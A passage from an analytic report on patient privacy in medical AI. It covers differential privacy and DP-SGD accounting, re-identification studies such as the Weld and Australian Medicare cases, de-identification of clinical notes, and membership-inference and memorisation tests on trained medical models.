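The allowance δ needs to be very small. If a hospital picked one of its n patients at random and published her full record, it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Dwork and colleagues reject this kind of "lottery" and want δ to be much smaller than 1/n. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, reports that researchers often set δ at around 1/n. A δ that large would allow a method to publish a random patient's record, although the methods those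 researchers use don't do this.

Differential privacy also limits what the attack on Alice can reveal. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish a result with privacy loss ε, the combined loss for a patient of both is at most 2ε. Processing a published result further doesn't add to the loss, so a developer can adapt a differentially private model without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't use the patients' records again.

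### Why rare diseases pay more

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of deaths in a group of patients. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital can protect the count by adding random noise y, drawn from the Laplace distribution with density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|y|). If the true count changes by 1, the density at any published number changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the definition holds with δ = 0.

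The average size of this noise is 1/ε, or one death at ε = 1, however large the group is. An error of one death moves the death rate by half a percentage point in a group of 200 patients and by ten points in a group of 10. About one time in twenty, the noise exceeds three deaths, which moves the rate by more than 1.5 points in the larger group and more than 30 in the smaller one.

This is why the same privacy protection makes statistics less accurate for rare diseases. A hospital with ten patients who have a rare cancer can publish a nearly useless death rate, accept a larger ε or pool its data with other hospitals'. Small demographic groups have the same problem, and differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias, according to slides on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a publication by the US standards agency NIST.

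Publishing more figures about the same patients requires more noise in each figure, because the privacy losses add up. If the hospital wants to publish 20 counts with a total ε of 1, it can use an ε of only 0.05 for each, and the average error rises to 20 deaths. Researchers therefore call the total ε a privacy budget. But if the counts cover separate groups of patients, each patient affects only one count, so every count can use the full ε.

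### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability p that Doyle's record is in the training data. This matters if, for example, the dataset contains only people with lung cancer. With δ = 0, the attacker's belief after seeing the result can be at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, prove limits for a wide range of attacks with this formula. For membership, it gives these maximum beliefs:

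| Belief beforehand | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 17% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 0.2% | 23% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient's record is in the dataset can become at most 73% sure. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee. These limits apply to the best possible attacker, who may already know every other record in the dataset. They don't predict how well a typical attacker would do.

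The definition also limits the share of people in the data whom an attacker can correctly identify for a given rate of false alarms. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people who aren't in the data can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those who are. At ε = 8, the calculated limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attacker.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

A neural network has far more numbers to protect than a death count. The usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed from the ordinary way of training a network. A network's estimates depend on its parameters, written θ, which can number in the millions. Training adjusts them in small steps, each using a random batch of records. In DP-SGD, each step works like this:

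1. The program picks each of the N records with probability q = L/N, so that an average batch contains L records.
2. For each record xᵢ in the batch, it computes a separate gradient, gᵢ = ∇loss(θ, xᵢ). The gradient is the direction in which the model's error on that record rises fastest.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, using ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). If C is 1 and Doyle's gradient has length 5, the program divides it by 5. It leaves gradients shorter than C alone.
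4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter, and divides by L. This gives g̃ = (1/L) × (Σḡᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I)).
5. It updates the parameters by moving against the noisy gradient, θ ← θ − ηg̃, where η sets the size of the step.
6. It adds the privacy loss from this step to a running total. The developer can stop training when the total reaches the chosen ε.

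Clipping has to come before averaging, since otherwise one unusual record could dominate the batch. After clipping, Doyle's record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Larger batches reduce the noise in the average. With σ = 4, C = 1 and 1,000 records in a batch, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of only 0.004 after averaging. But patients whose outcomes the model predicts badly tend to have the longest gradients, so clipping can remove more of what it would learn from unusual cases. This may be one reason Mohammadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell more for some demographic groups than for others.

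The method used for the last step, adding up the losses, can change ε substantially. Abadi and colleagues give an example with a 1% chance of picking each record at each step, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, so training uses each record about 100 times. The best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34, and their new method gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training. The new method let them prove a stronger limit but did not make the model safer. When two studies report different values of ε, part of the difference may therefore come from how they added up the losses.

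The accounting also assumes that the program picks each record independently. According to Abadi and colleagues, programmers usually shuffle the records and divide them into batches because this is faster. The proof then applies to a slightly different procedure from the one that trained the model.

DP-SGD protects against someone who has the finished model and knows exactly how the developer trained it. It does not protect the original records on the developer's computer, which hackers can still steal.

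### One image or one patient

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but a patient may have many. Abadi and colleagues count one image with its label as a record. If Doyle has ten radiographs in the dataset, hiding her participation requires comparing the dataset with and without all ten. Removing each one can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing ten can change it by up to e^(10ε). If ε = 1 for each image, then ε = 10 for the patient, and the attacker who started at 50% could become 99.995% sure.

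The allowance δ can grow even faster. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule under which k images from one patient turn δ into k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. For ten images at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the patient's δ is about 0.81. The paper's own training used ε = 1.99 and δ = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per image, and some patients had as many as 124 images. By this rule, δ passes 1 at the seventh image, and the guarantee then rules out nothing. The patients with the most images are often the sickest, so patients with the most sensitive records may get the least protection.

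Privacy guarantees in medical research often cover each image rather than each patient. *Differentially private federated deep learning for multi-site medical image segmentation* (2021) states that its guarantees don't apply to whole patients. In its strictest setting, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of each radiograph to ε = 1. One of its five collections, ChestX-ray14, averages 3.6 images per patient. A patient with four images would have ε = 4, which raises the limit on the attacker's belief from 73% to 98%.

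A guarantee can also miss patients when developers start, as they often do, with a network already trained on other data. Developers conventionally treat those data as public, but if they include patient records, the guarantee for the later training doesn't cover them. The researchers in the same study therefore also tested a version that used DP-SGD for the earlier training, which reduced accuracy.

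In DP-SGD, multiplying ε by the number of images a patient has overstates the privacy loss, because random sampling rarely puts all of those images in the same batch. Ganesh (2024) shows how to calculate the loss more exactly in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*. A patient with more images still gets weaker protection.

A better solution is to treat each patient as one record from the start. The program picks patients instead of images, combines the gradients from all of a patient's images, and clips the total to C. Doyle then has the same ε whether she has one radiograph or ten. *P3SGD* (2019) defines privacy this way for pathology images, where one patient may supply many small pieces of tissue. But a patient with 124 images can influence each step no more than a patient with one, so the model may learn less from long medical histories.

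Some researchers protect only part of an image. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026) assumes that the sensitive content, such as a face or a lesion, fits inside a limited area. This assumption permits a stronger guarantee for the same amount of noise, but the paper recommends protecting the whole image when the location of the sensitive content is unknown. Chest radiographs seem to be such a case, since Packhäuser and colleagues' network recognised patients mainly by their lungs and ribs.

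### What the theory leaves open

The mathematics can establish what each value of ε permits, but not which value is acceptable. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, calls this "a social question", complicated by the way a person's privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime of studies. Neither HHS nor the European Data Protection Board sets a number, so the law doesn't settle it either. NIST published its guidelines partly because vendors' claims are difficult to judge without standards. The choice is hardest for medical models. At ε = 10, the formal limit on a well-informed attacker is practically worthless, but Mohammadi and colleagues found in their review that these models generally stayed useful near that value and often lost accuracy near ε = 1.

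Even a very small ε doesn't prevent harm from true findings about a population. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. Mary would pay more whether or not the study included her, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of her privacy. The finding may also persuade her to quit. Doyle would be in a similar position if an insurer used a model to raise premiums for former smokers whose radiographs resemble hers. Dwork's distinction is sensible, because a definition that prohibited such findings would prohibit medical research.

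The gap between the best possible attacker and a real one is also hard to measure. Swanberg and colleagues narrow it by accounting for how likely an attacker is to succeed without the model. They tested the resulting limits on an attacker's success against attempts to extract personal details from a language model and to reconstruct missing columns of a table, and found that the risk depended heavily on how easy the secret was to guess. At ε = 8, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret number could raise that chance to at most 0.3%.

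Diagnoses are much easier to guess than hospital numbers. An attacker might start with the 2.4% rate of lung cancer that Raghu and colleagues found among people with a history of smoking. If ε limits the effect of replacing Doyle's record with someone else's, as in Swanberg and colleagues' definition, the attacker's estimate of the probability that she has lung cancer could rise to 6.3% at ε = 1 and 98.7% at ε = 8. An ε that protects a hospital number well may therefore guarantee very little about outcome data.

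Real attackers may fall far short of these limits. Swanberg and colleagues note that many systems already use values of ε that give almost no formal guarantee against the best possible attacker, and that the strongest known attacks on these systems fail when the attacker knows even slightly less than that. People often cite these failures as evidence that a large ε is safe in practice, but a better attack could prove them wrong.

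## Re-identification tests on released patient records

In a re-identification test, researchers take records without names and use outside information to work out whose they are. In the best tests, someone who knows the patients' identities then checks the matches. Researchers have identified as few as 2 patients in 15,000 and as many as 43% of the people they looked for. Much of the difference comes from what they knew beforehand.

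### Governor Weld and the voter list

In 1997, Massachusetts planned to share the medical insurance records of state employees. It had removed names and addresses but kept birth dates, sex and five-digit ZIP codes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the record of the governor, William Weld. She recounts in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that she paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where he lived. Weld's birth date, sex and ZIP code matched only one of the 54,805 voters on the list and only one record in the insurance file. The case strongly influenced HIPAA, whose Safe Harbor method removes full birth dates and the last two digits of the ZIP code.

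The match was less certain than people usually make it sound. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's population, so it could have missed another man with Weld's birthday. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in his ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%. But the voter list had already ruled out the registered men, so this figure overstates the doubt. If 35% of the men were unregistered, as Barth-Jones estimates for Cambridge adults, the chance rises to about 85%.

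A better objection is that Weld was an unusual target. He had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital he went to, the tests he had, his diagnosis of influenza and his discharge the next day. Someone who had read the news could have recognised his record without a voter list. An attacker looking for an ordinary employee would not have known such details, or even whether the person was in the file.

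### Matching news stories to hospital stays

Sweeney's next well-known test used the kind of information a neighbour or employer might have. Washington State sold, for $50, a file of 648,384 hospital stays, nearly all of the state's stays in 2011. The file gave each patient's age in months, ZIP code, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney compared it with 81 newspaper reports of people taken to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults, and found a single matching record for 35 of them, or 43%. An independent reporter contacted patients and confirmed the matches. Some of the records also included drug use or sexually transmitted diseases.

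In this attack, the newspaper supplied the name and the file covered almost every hospital stay in the state, so a unique match was likely to be right even without a complete list of residents. But the file was much more detailed than Safe Harbor allows, which was legal because HIPAA does not bind states when they release such data. Washington responded by restricting the full version to applicants who pass a review. Anyone can still buy a redacted version after signing an agreement.

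In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the test in Maine and Vermont, where the files were less detailed than Washington's. They found unique matches for 69 of 244 people in the news in Maine and 16 of 47 in Vermont. When they reduced the files to the Safe Harbor level, 8 matches remained in Maine and 5 in Vermont. These unique matches are weaker evidence of re-identification than the confirmed matches in Washington.

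### Australia's Medicare release

On 1 August 2016, Australia's health department published online the billing records of a random 10% of people in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The records covered medical services since 1984 and prescriptions since 2003. According to the privacy regulator's report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018), the department had encrypted the numbers of patients and doctors, kept only the year of birth and one of four broad regions, and removed very rare services. It had also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days.

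Within six weeks, Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne reversed the encryption of the doctors' numbers. The department took the file down the day it found out, after about 1,500 downloads. The three then showed in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that they could identify patients without breaking encryption, by comparing records with known facts about a person. Using information from the web, they matched seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer, according to iTnews' *Health open data bungle meant Aussies could be identified*. The seven matches show that the attack was possible but do not give a success rate for the 2.5 to 2.9 million people in the file.

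The regulator found that the department had broken privacy law by exposing doctors' information and preparing the release carelessly. But it did not consider the patients "reasonably identifiable", because it was not convinced that the steps needed to identify them were reasonable. The Melbourne team objected in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) that they had confidently identified several patients. They had also said that the work needed only undergraduate computing skills. If so, the regulator interpreted "reasonably" too narrowly for a file that anyone in the world could download.

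### Why unique does not mean identified

The most widely quoted figures on re-identification come from studies that estimate how many people have a unique combination of details. Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code was unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put it at 63% in 2006, and slides by Barth-Jones (2020), in *Informing the Public*, list a later estimate by Sweeney of 28%. In 2019, Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated 99.98% for 15 demographic details, using a statistical model of how such details combine in the population. They did not reach that figure by putting names to records, but Evans's blog post *Anonymous Until It Isn't* repeats it as the share of Americans whom someone could correctly re-identify in any dataset.

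Barth-Jones' figures for Cambridge show that many people who were unique by birth date, sex and ZIP code could not have been re-identified from the voter list. Of about 88,000 adults, some 45,000 were probably unique, but about 16,000 of these were not on the list. An attacker could have looked up the other 29,000 but matched only those who were also in the insurance file, probably a small fraction. Some of these matches would still have been wrong, because a person who looks unique on an incomplete list may share their details with someone missing from it.

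Uniqueness also varies greatly between groups. About a thousand 20-year-old men lived in Weld's ZIP code, which is close to Harvard and MIT, and only about 6% of them would have had a birthday that none of the others shared.

Rocher and colleagues' estimate answers the objection about incomplete lists. If almost nobody in the country shares a person's 15 details, it hardly matters who is missing from the attacker's list. The attacker still has to know all 15 details, with a name attached, and the released file has to contain them. A file whose only demographic details were Doyle's age and a three-digit postcode would not contain all 15, although someone who knew her diagnoses and test results could use those to identify her.

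### Tests at the HIPAA standard

The main evidence that HIPAA's standard works is a 2011 test commissioned by the US health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). As Barth-Jones describes it, the team took about 15,000 records, de-identified under HIPAA's Safe Harbor rules, of Hispanic patients admitted to one hospital system between 2004 and 2009. The team compared these with a commercial database of named people, and the hospital system checked the suspected matches. Two were correct, or 0.013% of the records. Under the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the risk was below 0.22%.

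Sweeney objects that the ONC team only repeated the Weld attack, using data stripped under HIPAA of the details that had made it work. Other methods might have done better. Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested this in *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, using data from a study of pollution in 50 Californian homes. One team tried to identify participants while another held the correct names. In a neighbourhood where most residents owned their homes, the first team compared details such as the number of rooms and the year of construction with property tax records. They correctly named 8 of 32 participants. When the file gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, they correctly named one.

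These were not hospital records, which don't usually say how many bedrooms a patient's home has. The attackers also knew which small communities the study had covered. But the result supports Sweeney's objection that a test using only demographic details can miss risks from the other details, which make up most of a patient's record.

The ONC test and the newspaper tests also measured different risks. In the ONC test, a stranger with a commercial database could name 2 in 15,000 of the people in the file. In Maine, someone who already knew that a person had been in hospital could pick out that person's record in 8 of 244 cases. The ONC test is closer to the risk Doyle faces from a data broker, and the Maine test is closer to the risk from a colleague who knows when she had her radiograph.

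A stranger's chances of re-identifying a patient depend on where the patient lives. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, estimated the risk in each state from an attacker using voter lists. Barth-Jones reports that between 0.01% and 0.25% of each state's population was vulnerable under Safe Harbor, and that the cost per person identified ranged from $0 to $17,000.

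A systematic review by El Emam and colleagues in 2011 found only 14 published re-identification attacks. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of these were on health data, and that only the ONC test used health data that met an existing standard. The 2011 review predates the Washington and Australian cases and could not count unpublished attacks. Sweeney says that more than 20 academic publications rejected her work on the Weld case, and that an Illinois court sealed her method after she identified children from their type of cancer, ZIP code and date of diagnosis.

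### Notes with the names removed

None of the six attacks on health data involved doctors' notes. Ford and colleagues describe three ways to identify a patient from a note: the software that removes identifying details may have missed a name or address, the attacker may recognise an unusual event, or the attacker may work out the code that replaced the patient's hospital number. Their examples of unusual events include release from prison on a particular date and living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Palacios and colleagues add that a named specialist centre, a rare diagnosis and a visit date can together identify a child with cancer.

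Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk of re-identifying patients from their notes is very low when hospitals keep the notes in a secure research environment. They multiply three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker can tell the missed identifier from the invented names around it, and that the attacker gets access to the notes. The best software misses 1–3% of identifiers, and they put the other two near zero. One of the researchers works for Akrivia Health, a company that processes such notes.

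The calculation uses the miss rate for each identifier, but a letter may contain dozens. If software catches 99% of identifiers and its misses are independent, about 40% of letters with 50 identifiers will still contain at least one. The calculation also covers only missed identifiers, so it excludes cases like the man with the broken lift. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on controlling access, and it doesn't apply to notes that a hospital sends to a developer.

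In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could use a language model to re-identify patients from de-identified notes. They trained the model to match notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to a list of patients with details such as birth date, sex and address. After the best of three de-identification programs had masked everything it recognised as an identifier, the model still matched 9% of notes to the right person among several thousand. Some of these notes may have contained identifiers that the program missed. The researchers had also picked notes with many identifying details, because their attack worked poorly on ordinary ones.

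Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, another New York hospital. After a standard program had removed identifiers, they trained a model to predict six facts about each patient or visit: sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. They then calculated how often an attacker would find the right patient by choosing at random from all patients who matched the predictions. The highest success rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the highest rate from always guessing the most common answers.

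The medical content itself partly revealed where patients lived. A model given only the diagnosis predicted the patient's borough with an AUROC of 58.6%. Given the whole de-identified note, it reached 78.4%, close to the 82.8% it reached with the original. Removing names could not have prevented this, because where people live affects which illnesses they get and what doctors write about them.

Both attackers had a list of the hospital's patients and, for training, notes from the same hospital with known answers. An employee or a hacker might have both, but a developer would usually have neither. On the other hand, both tests used models with roughly 110 to 125 million parameters, far smaller than current ones, so the results don't show how well a leading model from 2026 would do.

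### Privacy and usefulness measured on the same documents

Software that misses fewer names usually also removes more harmless words. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off and the success of attacks on the same documents, which were 400 German cardiology letters along with court judgments, news and emails. The researchers combined 13 detection programs and replaced everything that at least one of them flagged.

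In the letters, this missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. It also altered about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers and left an identifier of some kind in 9.5% of the letters. The effect on usefulness was small, since combining all 15 tested programs lowered the score for extracting medications by 0.02 from 0.371. That score was already low, so the drop may not show what a better extraction program would lose.

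The first attacker tried to match the invented names to a public list of how common different names are, and identified nobody. The second had other documents about the same people and compared the words around each name. On the emails, this attacker ranked the right person first out of 3,697 candidates 72% of the time before the names were replaced, and at most 3.9% of the time afterwards. When the researchers replaced a name only if at least two programs agreed on it, they left 1,816 names in the emails instead of 152, and a simpler version of the attack succeeded five times as often. Better detection made no difference to the first attacker, though the researchers had expected it to help that attack. Hospitals should therefore put their effort into finding every name. The strongest language models might help, but *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* points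 out that they run on outside companies' servers, where hospitals often cannot send notes.

Maier (2026), in a blog post also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that replacing names in clinical text "has become very safe", but the evidence for patients' letters is weaker than that. The letters' real names had already been removed, so the researchers inserted artificial ones. They also left dates unchanged and did not count them as leaks. The second attack succeeded on only 2.7% of the letters even before the names were replaced, so its failure afterwards is weak evidence that the replacement protects patients. The emails were a fairer test, but they weren't medical.

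### Radiographs, head scans and photographs

To identify someone from an image, an attacker needs another image of the same person. Packhäuser and colleagues' method requires a chest radiograph labelled with the person's name, which few outsiders have. The researchers did not identify anyone by name in their study.

A head scan is easier to match to a person, because software can reconstruct the face from it. *Data After Death* (Khorsandi, Mansoury and colleagues, 2026), a review of the ethics of using burn patients' images, cites research showing that face recognition can match faces rebuilt from MRI scans to publicly available photographs. An attacker would therefore need only a photograph from social media. Hospitals can remove the face from a head scan before sharing it. Removing identifying features from photographs of burns is harder, because the scars that identify a patient may be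 what the model has to learn from.

### Has de-identification failed?

The law professor Paul Ohm argued in 2009 that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but never both. Jiang and colleagues agree, as do Meeder and Doerr, who call trying to keep data anonymous an "unwinnable contest". But Barth-Jones and the law professor Jane Yakowitz argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of re-identification, and that society would lose valuable research if it stopped sharing de-identified data.

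Those who think the risk is small can reply that HIPAA's standard was never meant to eliminate it, as Deven McGraw, then a senior privacy official at HHS, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. They can also point out that the most striking attacks relied on files that fell short of HIPAA's standard, targeted famous patients, or came from attackers who had the hospital's own patient list. Barth-Jones adds that altering data too heavily can distort the statistics doctors rely on, which also harms patients.

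The critics' best answer is that a lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Someone who identifies an employee's record to deny them a promotion has no reason to publish the result, and the employee may never find out. Yoo and colleagues point out that agreements forbidding re-identification can also stop honest researchers from reporting weaknesses. A low average risk may not reassure a patient who has a rare disease or an inquisitive employer.

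The two sides disagree less about what hospitals should do. The Melbourne researchers say that publishing detailed patient records openly is not secure, and the Australian regulator doubted that anyone could make such a large and detailed file safe to publish and still useful. Ford and colleagues offer reassurance only about secure research environments. The evidence supports both positions. Detailed records are unsafe to publish openly, but a stranger with a commercial database can identify very few patients from the demographic details that Safe Harbor allows.

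Doyle's record falls between these cases, because her hospital wants to send a detailed file to one developer under contract. The evidence for this situation is thin, because none of these tests had an attacker try to name patients from full HIPAA-compliant records, including notes, using a leading language model and only information an outsider could obtain, and then had the hospital check the names.

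## Privacy attacks on trained medical models

A model's predictions may reveal that Doyle's record was in its training data, even after the developer deletes her file. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) first demonstrated this attack, called membership inference. The attacker asks the model for a prediction, as any user would, and studies the answer. Ruth Ntumba of Imperial College London explains that "attack" here does not mean hacking.

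### How confidence gives a patient away

Training adjusts a model until its estimates fit the known answers, so the model is usually slightly more confident about records it trained on than about new ones. The attacker uses this difference to choose between two hypotheses, that Doyle's radiograph was in the training data and that it was not:

1. The attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with her radiograph and some without it.
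2. The attacker records how confident each reference model is in the correct finding for her radiograph. This shows what to expect under each hypothesis.
3. The attacker asks the target model about the same radiograph and works out which hypothesis explains its confidence better.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, calculate how well this can work for a single record. They convert each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and assume that these follow a bell curve under each hypothesis. The attack's AUROC for the record is then

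Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5. If training on Doyle's radiograph raises the typical confidence from 50% to 88%, the AUROC is 99.8% and the attacker can almost always tell. If it raises the confidence only to 52.5%, the AUROC is 56%, which is little better than guessing.

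### When membership is a diagnosis

What an attacker learns depends on who else is in the training data. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who finds out that a person's blood test was included also learns that the person had cancer. "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk," Moritz Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. In the Technical University of Munich's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), he imagines a cancer survivor who let researchers use her data. Years later, an insurer learns that her data was used to train a tumour model and raises her premium, and she may never find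 out why.

Many diagnostic models would reveal less than this. A model that distinguishes lung cancer from healthy lungs needs healthy patients in its training data, so finding Doyle's radiograph there would show only that she had been a patient at a particular hospital. The danger is greater with models that choose a treatment or predict how a disease will progress, because all the patients in their training data have the disease.

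### Scoring each patient separately

Earlier studies mostly pooled all the records in a dataset and reported one success rate for the attack. Knolle and colleagues instead scored each patient. They used seven datasets: two of chest radiographs, and one each of mammograms, skin images, retinal images, heart tracings and emergency department records. The emergency dataset had 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so each patient's records were used to train about 100 of the models. A patient's score was the attack's highest AUROC on any of her records, since finding one record in the training data is enough to show that her data were used.

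Every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients, and the attack was nearly always right for some of them, although it did little better than guessing on average across all records. Careless training does not explain these patients' exposure, because the researchers took steps to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, and their models diagnosed almost as well as published ones.

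Using each patient's highest score inflates the results for patients with many records, because some records will score high by chance. But with 200 models, chance would raise the score of a patient with 20 harmless images from 50% to only about 58%. A more important limitation is that the attacker must have the particular record that exposes the patient.

### How a safe average hides 50 patients

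In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 5,000 are in a model's training data. An attack that tries to determine who is in the training data is always right about 50 of the patients and no better than a coin toss for the other 9,950. It would classify about 5,025 patients correctly (50 + 4,975), or 50.25%. Random guessing would get 5,000 right, give or take 50, so an auditor who tested a single model could not distinguish this attack from luck.

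Testing the attack on 200 models makes it clear which patients are exposed. The attack is right about each of the 50 exposed patients all 200 times, and about each of the others roughly 100 times. An attacker with enough reference models could find the exposed patients in much the same way and ignore the rest.

Researchers also use a stricter measure: the share of people in the training data that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only one outsider in 10,000. In this example it would be about 0.5%, compared with 0.01% for guessing. That gap is a warning sign, but an auditor could easily find 0.5% reassuring, and the figure doesn't show who is exposed. Knolle and colleagues found that this measure also failed to capture the risk to individual patients.

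An attacker still cannot be certain that a patient with a high score was in the training data. Half of the patients in these experiments were, but in a real attack the share is often smaller. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates are in the data, an attack that flags 99% of those 100 and 1% of the others will flag 99 people from each group.

### Larger models and smaller groups

Larger models exposed more patients. For the skin images, Knolle and colleagues counted the patients for whom the attack's AUROC was at least 95%. There were none for the smallest network, which had about 1.5 million parameters, 1 in 10,000 for a larger network, and 1 in 1,000 for a much larger vision transformer. The proportion rose to 1 in 10 when they trained the same kind of transformer on images of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64, so some of the increase seems to come from more detailed images.

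The 1-in-10 figure comes from the dataset that least resembles a hospital's. It has only 16,523 images, taken from public skin atlases, and no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a separate patient. They also did not retune the training settings for the larger networks. In one of the radiograph datasets, with 224,313 images, exposure also rose with network size but was generally lower. The transformers had higher exposure than the smaller networks on that dataset but diagnosed less well.

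Unusual patients were more exposed. A model can learn a pattern shared by thousands of radiographs without depending on any one of them, but each record has more influence when only a few patients have a condition. Among the 1% of emergency records that were most exposed, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common than in the whole dataset. Records of Black patients were 31% more common, and those of cancer patients 18% more common. Among the most exposed mammograms, those with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models were estimating breast density and never received the tumour findings.

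Group size explains only part of this, since its correlation with exposure was weak to moderate. Knolle and colleagues still conclude that a trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, because a model has to fit unusual records closely to do well on similar patients later. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores still exceeded the limit the guarantee implied, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had several.

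### Asking a model for the rest of the record

Some medical models predict the next events in a patient's record or write clinical notes. An attacker can give such a model part of a record and ask for the rest. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) designed six tests to measure how much an attacker needs to know for this to work, and whether the result would harm the patient. They ran the tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital.

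In one test, researchers gave the model a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the patient's record, after removing any codes related to a sensitive condition. They then generated many possible continuations of the record and flagged the patient if more than 30% of them contained the condition. With age alone, they flagged nobody. With 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of these patients had one.

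A good model should be able to infer some diagnoses, so a correct prediction isn't necessarily a leak. The model predicted HIV for one patient after a test showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is a sound medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little other information, which is harder to explain. Tonekaboni and colleagues checked such cases by changing the patient's age. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may have memorized one patient's record. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction persisted at similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. Their membership test found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. They recommend extra caution with small groups, such as people over 85 or with a diagnosis that appears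 only once.

This approach cannot easily separate memory from inference, because any useful model predicts better with more information. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner test in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on 228,508 patients from the same database and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so any success above 50% must come from memory. The model's AUROC for the labels was 54.9% for patients in the training data and 50.0% for others. A model they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored 100%, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

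The same researchers also tested whether their model would reveal depression diagnoses. They prompted it with the shortest opening of a record that matched only one patient in the training data. Among patients with depression, the model predicted the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for those in its training data and 16.8% for those outside it. The model had therefore retained some information about its patients, but the attack did not recover their diagnoses. The model was small, with about 50 million parameters.

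### Language models trained on clinical notes

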